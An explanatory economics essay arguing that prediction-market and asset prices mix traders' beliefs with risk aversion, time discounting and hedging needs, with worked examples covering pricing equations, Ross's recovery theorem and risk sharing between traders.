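# Why a market price is not simply an average of traders' beliefs about value

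## What would it mean for a price to be an average of beliefs?

A market price is the rate at which traders exchange money for an asset, such as a share in a company. Investors and journalists often read it as what traders, taken together, think the asset is worth. This reading is most explicit on prediction markets, where traders buy and sell event contracts. An event contract pays one dollar if a stated event happens and nothing otherwise, so its price lies between zero and one dollar and looks like a probability. When a contract trades at 53 cents, people usually say that "the market believes" the event has a 53% chance of happening.

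The exchanges themselves encourage this reading. Kalshi, a US exchange, tells newcomers that at 65 cents the market assigns the event a 65% probability. Polymarket, a rival, writes in its documentation that the price "directly represents the market's belief". News organisations have adopted this reading too. Rupar and Legum (2026), in *How Kalshi infects the news*, counted 58 articles that the business channel CNBC had published since its December 2025 deal with Kalshi that did little more than point readers to a Kalshi market, under headlines such as "Traders predict". Sataua (2026), in *Most Americans oppose election betting*, reported that by October 2026 television networks were adding prediction-market prices to their coverage of the US midterm elections.

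If a price were literally an average of beliefs, three traders who gave an event chances of 40%, 50% and 69% would produce a price of 53 cents. But no exchange calculates that average or asks traders for their probabilities. Traders submit orders, each with a price and a quantity, and the exchange matches them. In Polymarket's example of a new market, one trader offers 60 cents for a Yes contract and another offers 40 cents for a No contract, which pays if the event does not happen. The two offers add up to a dollar, so the exchange turns that dollar into one Yes and one No, and the first price is 60 cents. The orders show what each trader is willing to pay, but neither trader has stated a probability. *Prices and Order Books*, a different page of Polymarket's documentation, is more accurate when it says the price reflects what traders are "willing to pay".

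Defenders of this reading have appealed to the economist Friedrich Hayek. Manski (2005), in *Interpreting the Predictions of Prediction Markets*, traces the argument to a 1992 article by Forsythe, Nelson, Neumann and Wright, which introduced researchers to the Iowa Electronic Markets, an early prediction market, and cited Hayek's 1945 essay *The Use of Knowledge in Society*. Hayek asked how an economy can use facts that no one person possesses in full. He wrote that "the mere fact that there is one price for any commodity" brings about the solution that a single mind with all the scattered information might have reached.

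In Hayek's example, tin becomes scarcer, either because a new use for it appears or because a source of supply disappears. Users everywhere economise on tin, and Hayek thought it very significant that they need not know which of the two happened. His "solution" is an allocation of tin in which marginal rates of substitution, the rates at which people would give up a little of one good for a little more of another, are the same in every use. The price brings people's trade-offs into line, and Hayek's argument does not involve averaging anyone's estimates. This is awkward for a forecaster, who cannot tell from a rise in price alone which of the two causes produced it.

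### Belief, marginal valuation and price

Much of the confusion comes from the word "value", which can mean what a trader expects an asset to pay, what a trader would give for a little more of it, or what it costs.

A trader's belief is the probability they give an event, or the payoff they expect from an asset, before any allowance for risk. A trader who gives an event a 60% chance expects a payoff of 60 cents from a contract that pays one dollar if the event happens and nothing otherwise. A trader's marginal valuation is the most they would pay for one more unit, given what they already hold. The price is the amount at which units change hands. Everyone faces the same price, but each trader has their own belief and marginal valuation.

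Belief and marginal valuation differ because an extra dollar matters more to a person in some circumstances than in others. Economists describe this with a utility function, a formula for how much a trader values each level of wealth. Marginal utility is the value of one extra dollar, and it normally falls as wealth rises. As Cochrane puts it in *Consumption-Based Model and Overview*, "The last bite is never as satisfying as the first." Under uncertainty, the trader ranks choices by expected utility, the probability-weighted average of the utilities of the possible outcomes.

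Suppose a trader with $100, whose utility is the logarithm of wealth, faces a coin flip to win or lose $50. Her wealth after the flip will be $150 or $50, an average of $100. But the average of the two logarithms is the logarithm of $86.60, so she is as happy with a sure $86.60 as with the flip and would pay up to $13.40 to avoid it. This preference for a sure sum over a gamble with the same average is risk aversion, which Perla's *Asset Pricing, Lucas Trees, and Options* defines with a two-outcome lottery like this one. A risk-neutral trader, whose marginal utility is constant, would pay nothing to avoid the flip. Only a risk-neutral trader's marginal valuation always equals her belief, leaving aside the cost of waiting for the payoff.

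Risk aversion is stronger when marginal utility falls more sharply. Pratt (2013), in *Risk aversion in the small and in the large*, a reprint of a 1964 paper, measures it by −u″(w)/u′(w), the rate at which marginal utility u′ declines at wealth w, relative to its own level. Risk tolerance is the inverse of that number and is measured in dollars. *Risk Aversion*, an open textbook chapter, gives a rule for small gambles: the amount a trader would pay to avoid the gamble is about half its variance divided by the trader's risk tolerance. A logarithmic trader's risk tolerance equals their wealth, here $100, so for the $50 flip the rule gives 2,500 ÷ 2 ÷ 100, or $12.50, compared with an exact figure of $13.40.

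Three forms of utility recur in the theory of prices, and the first is the log utility above. Under constant relative risk aversion (CRRA), a trader has the same attitude to betting a fixed share of wealth at every level of wealth. The formula is w^(1−γ)/(1−γ), where a larger γ means more aversion, and Cochrane notes that it becomes the logarithm as γ approaches 1. Under constant absolute risk aversion (CARA), a trader has the same attitude to betting a fixed number of dollars at every level of wealth. The formula is −e^(−w/T), where T is the risk tolerance. The table shows what each kind of trader would pay to escape a coin flip.

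| Utility | Risk tolerance at wealth w | $50 flip, wealth $100 | $50 flip, wealth $1,000 | $500 flip, wealth $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log | w | $13.40 | $1.25 | $134 |
| CRRA, γ = 2 | w/2 | $25.00 | $2.50 | $250 |
| CARA, T = 40 | 40 | $25.43 | $25.43 | $472 |

The log and CRRA traders barely mind the $50 flip once they are rich. At either level of wealth, the log trader would give up 13.4% of it to avoid a flip for half of everything they own, and the CRRA trader would give up 25%. The CARA trader would pay $25.43 to avoid the $50 flip at either level of wealth. That is hardly realistic for someone who has become ten times richer, but theorists like CARA because it makes the algebra of holdings simple.

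### Why a marginal valuation falls as the holding grows

Risk aversion can also push a trader's valuation of a contract above their belief, when the contract would offset a loss they are exposed to. *Topological Compression of Prediction Market Belief States for Event Forecasting* (2026) treats the Yes price of a busy market as a reflection of public belief, but it also gives the example of a trader exposed to falls in Bitcoin, who can buy a contract that pays if Bitcoin drops below some threshold as partial insurance.

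For example, a trader with logarithmic utility might expect to have $50,000 if Bitcoin drops and $150,000 if it doesn't, and consider the two outcomes equally likely. The trader's marginal utility is one divided by wealth, so an extra dollar adds three times as much utility if Bitcoin drops. The trader would therefore pay up to 75 cents for a first contract that pays $1 if Bitcoin drops, despite believing that the chance of a drop is only 50%.

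If the market price is 60 cents, the trader buys. Each contract increases the trader's wealth if the drop happens and reduces it otherwise, which narrows the gap between the two outcomes and makes the next contract worth less to the trader. After the trader buys 62,500 contracts for $37,500, wealth will be $75,000 after a drop and $112,500 otherwise. The trader then values another contract at 60 cents, the same as the market price, and stops buying. The trader believed throughout that the chance of a drop was 50%, so it would be a mistake to infer from the purchase that the trader thought a drop more likely than not.

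A hedger's buying shifts the Yes and No prices relative to each other. A Yes and a No together pay one dollar for certain, so attitudes to risk give nobody a reason to value the pair at anything else. Kalshi's guide therefore seems wrong to list hedging among the reasons why the two prices may not add up to a dollar.

Cochrane, in *Applying the Basic Model*, gives the general formula. Let x be what one unit of the asset will pay, c₀ the investor's consumption today and c₁ consumption when the payoff arrives. A small purchase costs some utility now and adds some later, and the investor is indifferent when the price per unit is

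v = E[ β · u′(c₁)/u′(c₀) · x ].

Here E is the average under the investor's own probabilities, and β is a discount for impatience. The investor's beliefs enter through E, and everything else about the investor, including wealth, other assets and income, enters through the marginal utilities. If v exceeds the market price, the investor buys more. Consumption then rises in the circumstances where the asset pays well, which lowers marginal utility there and reduces v until it equals the price.

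The CARA form turns this into a straight line. Ann, an invented trader, is thinking about a share whose payoff she expects to be 100, with a standard deviation of 20 and a bell-curve distribution around the average. Her utility is CARA with a risk tolerance of 40. If she holds q shares, her expected payoff is 100q and the variance is 400q². The half-the-variance rule is exact for CARA utility and a bell curve, however large the gamble, so she subtracts 400q² ÷ 2 ÷ 40, or 5q², for risk. The whole holding is worth 100q − 5q² to her, and its slope, the value of a little more, is her marginal valuation:

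100 − 10q.

With no shares, she would pay a rate of 100 per share for a small fraction of a share. With one share already in hand she would pay 90, with two 80, and with three 70. For a whole share she would pay the average rate over that step, which is 95 for the first share and 85 for the second. Her belief about the share's value stays at 100 throughout. The rate falls by 10 for each share she holds, which is the variance divided by her risk tolerance, 400 ÷ 40. A risk tolerance of 80 would halve this slope, and a standard deviation of 40 would quadruple it.

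### Market clearing

At a price of 80, Ann buys if she holds fewer than two shares and sells if she holds more. Every other trader decides the same way, using their own schedule. The market clears when the amount traders want to hold at the going price equals the amount that exists. If traders want more than exists, some of them bid the price up; if they want less, some lower their asking prices to find a buyer.

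Suppose there are four shares and only one other trader, who expects the share to pay 120, with the same standard deviation of 20, but has a risk tolerance of 20. That trader's marginal valuation is 120 − 20q. Suppose too that both traders take the price as given, as small traders in a large market would. At a price of 90, Ann wants one share and the other trader wants one and a half, so nobody wants the remaining one and a half. At 70, they want five and a half shares in total, which is more than exist. At 80, each wants two, and the market clears. This price is below both traders' expectations of 100 and 120, and so below their average of 110.

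If the second trader is instead a twin of Ann, who also expects 100 and has a risk tolerance of 40, the twin also wants two shares at 80, and the market clears at 80 again. Someone who saw only the price and both holdings could not tell the two cases apart, although the traders disagree about the payoff by 20 in the first and agree completely in the second. In both cases, they agree on what a little more of the share is worth to someone who already holds two.

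In real markets, this equality is less exact. On Polymarket, if the highest bid for a Yes is 34 cents and the lowest offer to sell is 40, the site displays 37 cents and calls it a 37% probability. A trader whose marginal valuation lies between 34 and 40 has no reason to accept either quote, so the displayed price is the midpoint of a range of possible valuations. A trader who owns none of an asset and cannot sell it short (sell borrowed units) may also value it below the price. The equality holds for active traders, those who are free to buy or sell a little more and have finished doing so.

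Angelini (2026), in *The Shape of Macroeconomic Beliefs*, lists the conditions under which the price of an event contract equals the probability of the event: risk-neutral traders, common priors (traders would hold the same probabilities if they had the same information), competitive trading, no fees and enough liquidity. Angelini describes the probabilities derived from Kalshi contracts on US inflation as a mixture of information, beliefs, risk preferences and the mechanics of trading. These probabilities still forecast headline monthly inflation better than repeating the previous month's figure did, with an average error of 0.169 percentage points against 0.331.

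Some defenders of prediction markets claim only that prices forecast well, not that they average traders' beliefs. *More on what Prediction Markets Mean*, a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, answered Manski by asking who had ever said that the price was the mean belief. That is a fair defence of markets as forecasting tools, but a weaker defence of the phrase "the market believes", which sounds like a statement about traders.

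Manski proved that even among risk-neutral traders, the price need not be the average of their beliefs. This raises the question of what someone who sees only a price can infer about those beliefs. Ann may also gain by trading with Bob when they agree on every probability, so we also need to ask what someone who sees a trade can infer about whether the buyer and seller disagree.

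## If everyone agreed on the odds, would the price equal the expected payoff?

The price would not generally equal the expected payoff. Ann and her twin both expected the share to pay 100, and the market still cleared at 80. The difference of 20 is a risk premium, the gap between an asset's expected payoff, discounted for time, and its price. Each trader already holds two shares and would be poorer if the share did badly, so neither will pay 100 to take on more of the same risk, even though neither is pessimistic or mistaken.

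### The pricing equation

To derive the formula for a marginal valuation, suppose an investor considers buying a small extra amount ξ of an asset at a price of p per unit. Again, c₀ and c₁ are consumption today and next year. The purchase reduces today's consumption by pξ dollars, which lowers utility by pξ · u′(c₀). Next year it adds xξ dollars to consumption, which raises utility by xξ · u′(c₁). The investor averages this gain over the possible outcomes and multiplies it by β.

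At the point where the investor stops trading, the gain equals the cost, and ξ cancels:

p · u′(c₀) = E[ β · u′(c₁) · x ].

Dividing by u′(c₀) gives the basic pricing equation:

p = E[ m · x ], where m = β · u′(c₁)/u′(c₀).

The right-hand side is the marginal valuation v from before, now equal to the market price. Economists call m the stochastic discount factor. It discounts next year's dollars, and it is stochastic (random) because the right discount depends on how next year turns out. The factor m is higher when consumption turns out lower, because an extra dollar then matters more.

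A bond that pays one dollar for certain has x = 1, so its price is E[m]. At an interest rate of 4%, that is about 96 cents. For a risky asset, the average of a product equals the product of the averages plus the covariance, which measures how far two quantities move together:

p = E[m] · E[x] + cov(m, x).

The first term is the expected payoff discounted for time, and the second is the adjustment for risk. Cochrane explains that an asset makes consumption more erratic if it pays well when the investor already feels rich and badly when the investor feels poor. Its covariance with m is negative, so it sells for less than its discounted expected payoff. House insurance makes consumption steadier because it pays out when the house has burned down, so homeowners knowingly pay more for it than they expect to get back.

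Volatility alone does not lower a price. Suppose a share in another company has an expected payoff of 100 and a standard deviation of 20, and its payoff is unrelated to that of the two shares Ann already owns. She would still pay for a small first piece of it at a rate of 100 per share, because such a small holding would hardly change the spread of her wealth.

The direction of the adjustment is much better understood than its size. Cochrane (2001), in *Asset Pricing*, reports that US shares had returned about 9% a year after inflation over the previous 50 years, of which about one point was interest and the other eight were a premium for risk. Total consumption, meanwhile, varied by only about 1% a year. To reconcile that premium with such steady consumption under CRRA utility, Cochrane needs a γ of about 50. A trader with that γ and $100 would pay about $8.70 to avoid a coin flip to win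 or lose $10, and few people would think themselves that cautious. Either people are far more averse to risk than economists had thought, or investors were lucky, or something is wrong with the model or the consumption data. Cochrane also tried the model on ten groups of US shares sorted by company size. Even with γ at 241, its errors were as large as the differences in returns between the groups, which it was meant to explain.

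### State prices and risk-neutral probabilities

A more convenient way to write the pricing equation is to list the possible circumstances next year, which economists call states, and to price each one separately. A state price is the price today of one dollar paid only if a particular state occurs. Putting x = 1 in that state and zero elsewhere gives

state price = probability of the state × β · u′(c₁ in that state)/u′(c₀).

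Any asset is then a bundle of such dollars, and its price is the sum of its payoffs, each multiplied by the state price.

Dybvig and Ross (2003), in *Arbitrage, State Prices and Portfolio Theory*, give an example with three equally likely states. A dollar paid only in the first state costs 30 cents, only in the second 20 cents, and only in the third 40 cents, so a sure dollar costs 90 cents. An asset that pays $2 in two of the states and $1 in the other has an expected payoff of $1.67, which is worth $1.50 after the discount for time. But the asset costs $1.40 if the $1 comes in the most expensive state and $1.60 if it comes in the cheapest. The odds of receiving $1 or $2 are identical, so the difference in price comes entirely from which states pay $2. Dybvig and Ross expect a dollar to cost the most, relative to the probability of receiving it, in times of scarcity such as recessions.

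Dividing each state price by the sum of the state prices gives the risk-neutral probabilities, which add up to one and here are 33%, 22% and 44% after rounding. A risk-neutral trader who believed these probabilities would value every asset at its market price. In the example, everyone actually believes that each state has a 33% chance, but the risk-neutral probabilities depend on marginal utility in each state as well as on beliefs.

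If a contract pays out almost at once, a Yes and a No together cost one dollar, so the Yes price is a risk-neutral probability. Reading a 53-cent price as traders' belief that the event has a 53% chance therefore requires assuming that an extra dollar is worth the same to them whether or not the event happens.

### Two prices for an even chance

He and Treich (2017), in *Prediction Market Bias under Risk Aversion and Heterogeneous Beliefs*, work out what happens when that premise fails. In their model, every trader has log utility, wealth *w* and the same belief *b* that the event will happen. If it does, each trader gains *D* apart from any trading, where *D* is negative if the event would hurt them. A trader who buys *a* contracts at price *p* will have *w* + *D* + *a*(1 − *p*) if the event happens and *w* − *ap* if it doesn't.

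One more contract adds 1 − p in the first case and costs p in the second. With log utility, marginal utility is one divided by wealth, so the trader stops buying when

b(1 − p) / (w + D + a(1 − p)) = (1 − b)p / (w − ap).

Solving for a gives the trader's demand:

a = [ w(b − p) − D·p(1 − b) ] / [ p(1 − p) ].

Contracts exist only in pairs, so for every buyer there must be a seller. Since all the traders are identical, they would all want to buy or all want to sell, and the market clears only where each wants none. Setting a to zero gives

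p = wb / ( w + D(1 − b) ).

Suppose each trader has $100 and believes the event has a 50% chance of happening. If each gains $50 when it happens, the price is 50 ÷ 125, or 40 cents. If each loses $50 when it happens, the price is 50 ÷ 75, or about 67 cents.

At a price of 50 cents, the traders who stand to gain would each want to sell 50 contracts, which would leave them with $125 either way instead of $150 or $100. Nobody would want to buy, so the price falls. At 40 cents the contract offers an expected return of 25%, just enough to stop traders from selling it even though it pays when they are already rich. In the other case, where the price is 67 cents, buyers lose a quarter of their money on average, as they might on an insurance policy. The traders all agree on the odds, and none of them is mistaken. If such events happen half the time, someone who reads these prices as probabilities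 will be wrong by 10 points in the first case and 17 in the second, and looking at more markets won't reduce the error.

These stakes are large, at half of each trader's wealth, and all are in the same direction. If half the traders stood to gain $50 and half to lose $50, the average stake would be zero and the formula would give 50 cents again. The two groups would then trade with each other, although they agree on the odds. He and Treich also prove that, with equal wealth and no stakes, log utility makes the price equal the average belief even when traders disagree. So the argument is weak for a contract on a football match and stronger for one on a recession, which would hurt nearly everyone.

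How far the price exceeds the expected payoff depends on traders' risk aversion, the size of which is unsettled. If everyone puts the chance of a recession at 20% and would consume 3% less in one, a contract that pays $1 in a recession costs 20.5 cents with log utility, which is a coefficient of relative risk aversion (γ) of 1. It costs 25 cents with a γ of 10, and 53 cents with the γ of 50 that Cochrane needed to explain share returns.

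### Waiting for the payoff

The event contracts discussed so far settle almost as soon as traders buy them, but a contract on an event two years away ties up a trader's money for two years. If the trader can earn 4% a year elsewhere, a two-year contract with an expected payoff of 20 cents is worth 18.5 cents today, even without an allowance for risk.

The No side is also worth less than its expected payoff, 74 cents rather than 80, so the pair is worth 92.5 cents. But the exchange collects a full dollar for each new pair. A risk-neutral trader who believes in a 20% chance therefore does better to buy neither side when the Yes price is between 18.5 and 26 cents. If everyone agrees on 20%, nobody has a reason to correct a price of 25 cents, even though it is higher than the probability they all believe.

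This range extends much further above 20 cents than below it, because the cheaper side ties up less money. A trader who can buy a Yes worth 20 cents for 18 expects to earn 11%. A trader who can sell it at 22, by buying a No worth 80 cents for 78, expects to earn only 2.6%, and could earn more from a bond. Prices therefore tend to drift towards 50 cents. The economist Werner Antweiler modelled this in 2012. In 2013 Lionel Page and Robert Clemen examined more than 500,000 trades on the exchange Intrade and found prices off by 4.7 to 10.9 points in markets with more than 100 days to run.

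Kalshi began paying interest on open positions in October 2024, and Polymarket did so in September 2025. Few long-dated markets have opened and closed since then, so there is little real data on whether this helps. Maresca (2026), in *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?*, ran simulated markets instead, with the language model GPT-5.2 playing every trader.

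Each session had ten traders with $10,000 each. Maresca told five that they had a high tolerance for risk and the other five that they had a medium one. The event had a true probability of either 5% or 95%. The traders did not know which, but each saw 200 private random draws made with that probability, enough for a fairly good estimate. They traded Yes and No contracts for ten rounds and then divided their remaining cash between a safe asset and a risky one. In half the sessions the event was four days away, so the other investments paid almost nothing. In the rest it was two years away, and the safe asset paid 8% while the risky one paid 20% on average. Maresca also varied whether contracts earned interest at the safe rate, and ran 100 sessions of each of the four combinations.

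| | 4 days, no interest | 2 years, no interest | 4 days, interest | 2 years, interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average error of the final price (points) | 2.0 | 2.8 | 2.0 | 2.1 |
| Share of wealth in contracts at the end | 74.9% | 16.9% | 74.4% | 61.6% |
| Final gap between best bid and offer (cents) | 1.3 | 2.7 | 1.1 | 2.3 |

Without interest, the longer wait added 0.72 points to the average error, and interest removed about 83% of that increase. The gap between the final price and the traders' own average belief also grew, from 1.6 points to 2.3, so the traders were not correcting prices they thought were wrong. The effect on participation was far larger than on accuracy.

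Maresca concludes that earlier work may have overstated the problem, since an extension of Antweiler's model gave a bias of about 6 points for these markets. But the two figures are not quite comparable, because 6 points is a shift in one direction and 0.72 is an increase in the average size of errors. If the four-day errors fell on both sides of the truth, a shift of two points towards 50% would cancel some of them and could raise the average by less than one point. The 83% is also a rough estimate, because the 0.60-point reduction behind it has a standard error of about 0.3. Language models that follow a one-line description of their attitude to risk may also not tie up money as people do. The result on participation is more convincing, because it is large and is what we would expect from the opportunity cost of capital.

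### Many beliefs fit one price

If a price mixes belief with marginal utility, someone who sees only that one price cannot separate them. Each row of this table describes a market of identical traders who all have log utility and $100, and where the contract costs 40 cents.

| Everyone's belief | What each trader gains or loses if the event happens |
|---|---|
| 30% | loses $35.71 |
| 40% | nothing |
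| 50% | gains $50 |
| 60% | gains $125 |

Observing more prices does not by itself separate probabilities from discount factors. *Misspecified Recovery* (Borovička, Hansen and Scheinkman, 2014) examines an economy that moves among n states. It has n² state prices, one for each move from a state today to a state next period. Each price is a probability times a discount factor, so the unknowns are n(n − 1) free probabilities and n² discount factors. With three states, an analyst has nine prices and fifteen unknowns. Doubling the probability of a move and halving its discount factor leaves its price unchanged, as long as the other probabilities adjust so that they still add up to one.

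Ross (2015), in *The Recovery Theorem*, points out that option prices on the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, imply a higher risk-neutral probability of a 25% fall in one month than past returns would suggest. Either traders think a crash is more likely than it has been in the past, or they will pay a lot to insure against one. Anyone using share options to judge the risk of a crash can't tell from the prices alone which explanation is right.

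### Ross's recovery theorem and its critics

Ross proved that a restriction on the discount factor makes the separation possible. The economy must have a finite number of states, each reachable from every other, and prices must allow no riskless profit. The odds and prices of each move between states must not depend on the calendar date. The important assumption, which Ross calls transition independence, is that the discount factor for a move from state i to state j has the form δ · h(j)/h(i), where δ is a constant discount for time and h is a positive number attached to each state. In the simplest case h is the marginal utility of consumption in that state, so marginal utility must be the same each time the economy returns to a given state.

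Two states are enough to show how the method works. Suppose that in good times a dollar next year costs 86.4 cents if it is payable only in good times and 12 cents if it is payable only in bad times. In bad times the same two dollars cost 38.4 and 48 cents. Let k be the marginal utility of a dollar in bad times relative to good. Each probability is its state price divided by the discount factor, and the probabilities of the two moves out of each state must add up to one. This gives two equations:

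- from good times: 0.864 + 0.12/k = δ
- from bad times: 0.384k + 0.48 = δ

Setting them equal gives k² − k − 0.3125 = 0. The only positive solution is k = 1.25, which makes δ equal to 0.96. In good times, the probability of moving to bad times is then 0.12 ÷ (0.96 × 1.25), or 10%, while the risk-neutral probability is 12.2%. With more states, the same step becomes a standard problem in matrix algebra, and the Perron–Frobenius theorem guarantees exactly one positive solution.

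Ross applied the method to S&P 500 options from 27 April 2011. The recovered probability that the index would fall by more than 32% in six months was 1.2%, compared with 0.08% in simulations based on returns from 1960 to 2010. The recovered average return was about 6% a year, compared with a historical 10%. Ross offered these numbers only as an illustration. With quarterly data, δ came out slightly above one, which casts some doubt on the estimates because it would mean that people prefer to receive money later rather than sooner.

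The theorem is correct, and the dispute is about the assumption of transition independence. The four prices in the two-state example fit equally well if traders, in good times, see a 5% chance of bad times instead of 10% and value a dollar in bad times at $2.40 of today's money. That discount factor does not have Ross's form. It implies that after a bad year and a recovery, marginal utility stays higher than if the bad year had never happened, as one would expect if recessions do lasting damage. Ross acknowledged a related limit, which is that the equations have infinitely many solutions when consumption grows at random without bound.

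Borovička and colleagues show that when shocks to the economy are permanent, or when investors care about the long run in ways that ordinary utility functions leave out, the probabilities recovered by Ross's method contain the long-run part of the risk premium as well as beliefs. The recovered probabilities therefore make the world look worse than investors think it is. To see how much worse, the economists used a well-known model by Ravi Bansal and Amir Yaron, in which growth and volatility drift slowly over time, and set the true probabilities themselves. The recovered probabilities had lower growth and higher volatility than the true ones, and were remarkably close to the risk-neutral probabilities that Ross was trying to improve on. The economists present this one calibrated model as evidence that the error could be large, not that it is.

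Jackwerth and Menner (2017), in *Does the Ross Recovery Theorem work Empirically?*, also found that the distributions Ross's method recovers from S&P 500 options are incompatible with the returns that followed, even after they added economically reasonable constraints. They attribute part of the failure to numerical instability. *Generalized Recovery* (2015) drops Ross's assumption that the odds stay the same from one period to the next, but it needs prices for more future dates than there are states, or than there are unknown parameters in the formula for marginal utility.

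Borovička and colleagues argue that to infer investors' beliefs from prices, an analyst needs something more, such as a restriction on the discount factor or the historical record of how often each state occurred. The analyst can learn investors' beliefs from the historical record only if those beliefs match it.

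## How can people who agree on every probability still gain by trading?

Two people can agree on the probability of every outcome for an asset and still differ in how much its risk bothers them. If they hold equal amounts of it, the one who minds the risk more can sell some to the other at a price that benefits both.

Two invented traders, Ann and Bob, each own one share and expect it to pay 100, with a standard deviation of 20. Ann's risk tolerance is 40 and Bob's is 120. Both have CARA utility and take the price as given, and there are only these two shares.

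Ann's marginal valuation falls by 10 for each share she holds, as before, and Bob's falls by 400 ÷ 120, or 3.33. With one share each, their marginal valuations are:

- Ann: 100 − 10 × 1 = 90
- Bob: 100 − 3.33 × 1 = 96.67

Bob would buy a small piece of a share at any price up to 96.67 per share, and Ann would sell one at any price above 90 per share. At a price p, Ann wants to hold (100 − p)/10 shares and Bob wants three times as many, 3(100 − p)/10. Together they want 4(100 − p)/10 shares. This must equal the two shares that exist, so the price is 95. At that price Ann wants half a share and Bob wants one and a half, so Ann sells Bob half a share for 47.50.

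Economists measure what each of them gains using the certainty equivalent, the sure sum a trader would accept in place of a risky holding. For q shares, it is 100q − 5q² for Ann and 100q − 1.67q² for Bob. The second term is the deduction for risk, which is a third as large for Bob because his risk tolerance is three times Ann's.

| | Ann before | Ann after | Bob before | Bob after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
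| Shares | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Expected payoff of the shares | 100 | 50 | 100 | 150 |
| Cash from the trade | 0 | +47.50 | 0 | −47.50 |
| Deduction for risk | 5 | 1.25 | 1.67 | 3.75 |
| Certainty equivalent | 95 | 96.25 | 98.33 | 98.75 |

Ann gives up 2.50 of expected wealth, but her deduction for risk falls by 3.75, so she is better off by 1.25. Bob gains the 2.50 and his deduction for risk rises by 2.08, so he is better off by 0.42. Ann was therefore right to sell at 95, even though she expects the share to pay 100.

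Ann and Bob could also have haggled. Ann would have accepted as little as 46.25 for the half-share and Bob would have paid as much as 47.92, so any price from 92.50 to 95.83 per share would have left neither of them worse off. Borch's *Problems in the Economic Theory of Insurance* makes the general point that many divisions of risk are Pareto-optimal, meaning that nobody can gain from a further change unless someone else loses, and that requiring everyone to trade at the market-clearing price selects one of them.

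### Sharing risk by risk tolerance

A division is Pareto optimal when, for each state, everyone places the same marginal value on a dollar paid in that state. Arnold proves this in *Financial Economics* by constructing a trade at a price halfway between two differing valuations. If Ann would pay 30 cents today for a dollar payable only in a recession, and Bob values that dollar at 20 cents, Bob can sell it to her for 25 cents and both gain. Once no such trade is left, the ratio of Ann's marginal utility to Bob's is the same in every state.

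With CARA utility, marginal utility at wealth w is e^(−w/T)/T, where T is risk tolerance. The ratio of Ann's marginal utility to Bob's stays the same in every state only if Ann's wealth divided by 40 minus Bob's wealth divided by 120 is constant. So whenever Ann's wealth falls by one dollar, Bob's must fall by three. Bob therefore carries three-quarters of the total risk, or one and a half of the two shares, which is what he holds after the trade.

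The same reasoning works for any number of CARA traders who agree on the odds. Each holds a fraction of the shares equal to their own risk tolerance divided by everyone's combined, and the price is

expected payoff − variance × number of shares ÷ combined risk tolerance.

For Ann and Bob that is 100 − 400 × 2 ÷ 160, or 95. The economist Karl Borch developed the theory for insurance companies that pass risks to one another. Robert Wilson's "The Theory of Syndicates" (1968) extended it to groups that make risky decisions together. Smith (2004), in *Risk Sharing, Fiduciary Duty, and Corporate Risk Attitudes*, derives the rule for small gambles with any utility function and credits Wilson with showing that it is exact for gambles of any size when risk tolerances are constant.

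The rule is a good approximation even when it isn't exact. Smith's example has three shareholders with risk tolerances of $2 million, $3.33 million and $3 million, and the tolerances of the last two change with their wealth. Under the rule, they would take 24%, 40% and 36% of a small gamble. For an even chance of $5 million or nothing, they would actually hold 22.9%, 39.7% and 37.4%.

Smith also finds that the price of this gamble is $1.80 million, although each holder, scaling up from their own part, would want the company to value the whole at about $2.15 million. A company that chose projects by market price would therefore prefer a sure $2 million, even though all three shareholders would rather have the gamble. This happens because a price measures the value of the next share, not the total benefit of holding the shares. Ann and Bob's two shares sell for 95 each, but together they are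 worth 195 to their holders, so the price is below even the average value of 97.50 per share.

How reliably markets reach an efficient division is less clear. Borch (1962) concluded in *Equilibrium in a Reinsurance Market* that traders who take the price as given will not in general reach one and would have to negotiate. Arnold's lectures include the first welfare theorem, under which competitive trade does reach one if people can buy a dollar payable in any state they choose. But Arnold warns that the theorem works poorly in practice. Before the financial crisis of 2007–2009, banks made loans tradable to spread their risk, which helped set off the crisis and carry it around the world.

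### Risks from outside the market

Risk tolerance is only one difference that can lead people to trade. Cochrane (2022), in *Portfolios for long-term investors*, notes that the average investor holds the market portfolio, which contains every asset in proportion to its total value. He advises investors to start from that fact and ask, "How are you different?" Advisor Perspectives' *Style Boxes Are Meaningless* (2021), an article for financial advisers about Cochrane's work, lists the possible answers: earning power, risk aversion, time horizon, risks that no one will insure, need for cash, and beliefs. Only beliefs involve disagreement. The article adds that departures from the average are zero-sum, so if one person holds less of an asset than average, someone else must hold more.

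A job is the most common source of outside risk. Suppose Ann works for the company whose share she owns, and her pay rises or falls by 50 cents for every dollar that the share does. Her pay carries the same risk as half a share, so her marginal valuation with one share is 100 − 10 × 1.5, or 85. Her twin has the same beliefs and the same risk tolerance of 40 but works elsewhere, and with one share has a marginal valuation of 90. They trade until each bears the risk of one and a quarter shares, so Ann sells her twin a quarter of a share at 87.50 per share. Ann still expects the share to be worth 100, as her twin does, though a colleague who saw her selling might suspect bad news about the company.

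Few people's pay follows a single share so closely. Cochrane's *A Mean-Variance Benchmark for Intertemporal Portfolio Theory* uses a regression to find the traded payoff closest to an investor's outside income. The investor can sell that payoff to offset as much of the income's risk as the market allows, but still bears the rest.

Sometimes two people have opposite risks that a trade can cancel. A farmer will harvest 1,000 bushels of wheat and a miller will need 1,000. Both think the price at harvest is equally likely to be $5 or $7 a bushel. Without a contract, the farmer will receive $5,000 or $7,000 and the miller will pay the same. If they agree now on $6 a bushel, the farmer will receive $6,000 and the miller will pay $6,000, whatever the price at harvest. The agreed price equals the expected price here only because the two risks are the same size. If farmers had more wheat to sell in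 advance than millers wanted to buy, someone else would have to buy the rest, and would want a price below $6 for taking on the risk.

### Horizon, wealth and cash

The same bond can be safe for one person and risky for another. Suppose interest rates are 4%. A bond that pays $100 in ten years, with no payments before then, costs $67.56. Everyone agrees that in a year's time rates will be either 3% or 5% and will then stay there. Someone who puts $67.56 into the ten-year bond or into a one-year bond faces these outcomes:

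| | Money in one year | Money in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Buy the ten-year bond | $76.64 or $64.46 | $100 for certain |
| Buy the one-year bond, then reinvest | $70.26 for certain | $91.67 or $108.99 |

A couple saving for a house next year should avoid the ten-year bond, and someone who will retire in ten years should avoid the one-year bond, if neither worries about inflation. If each owns the wrong bond, they can swap at the market price and both get rid of their risk. Both would want this swap even if they had the same forecasts of interest rates.

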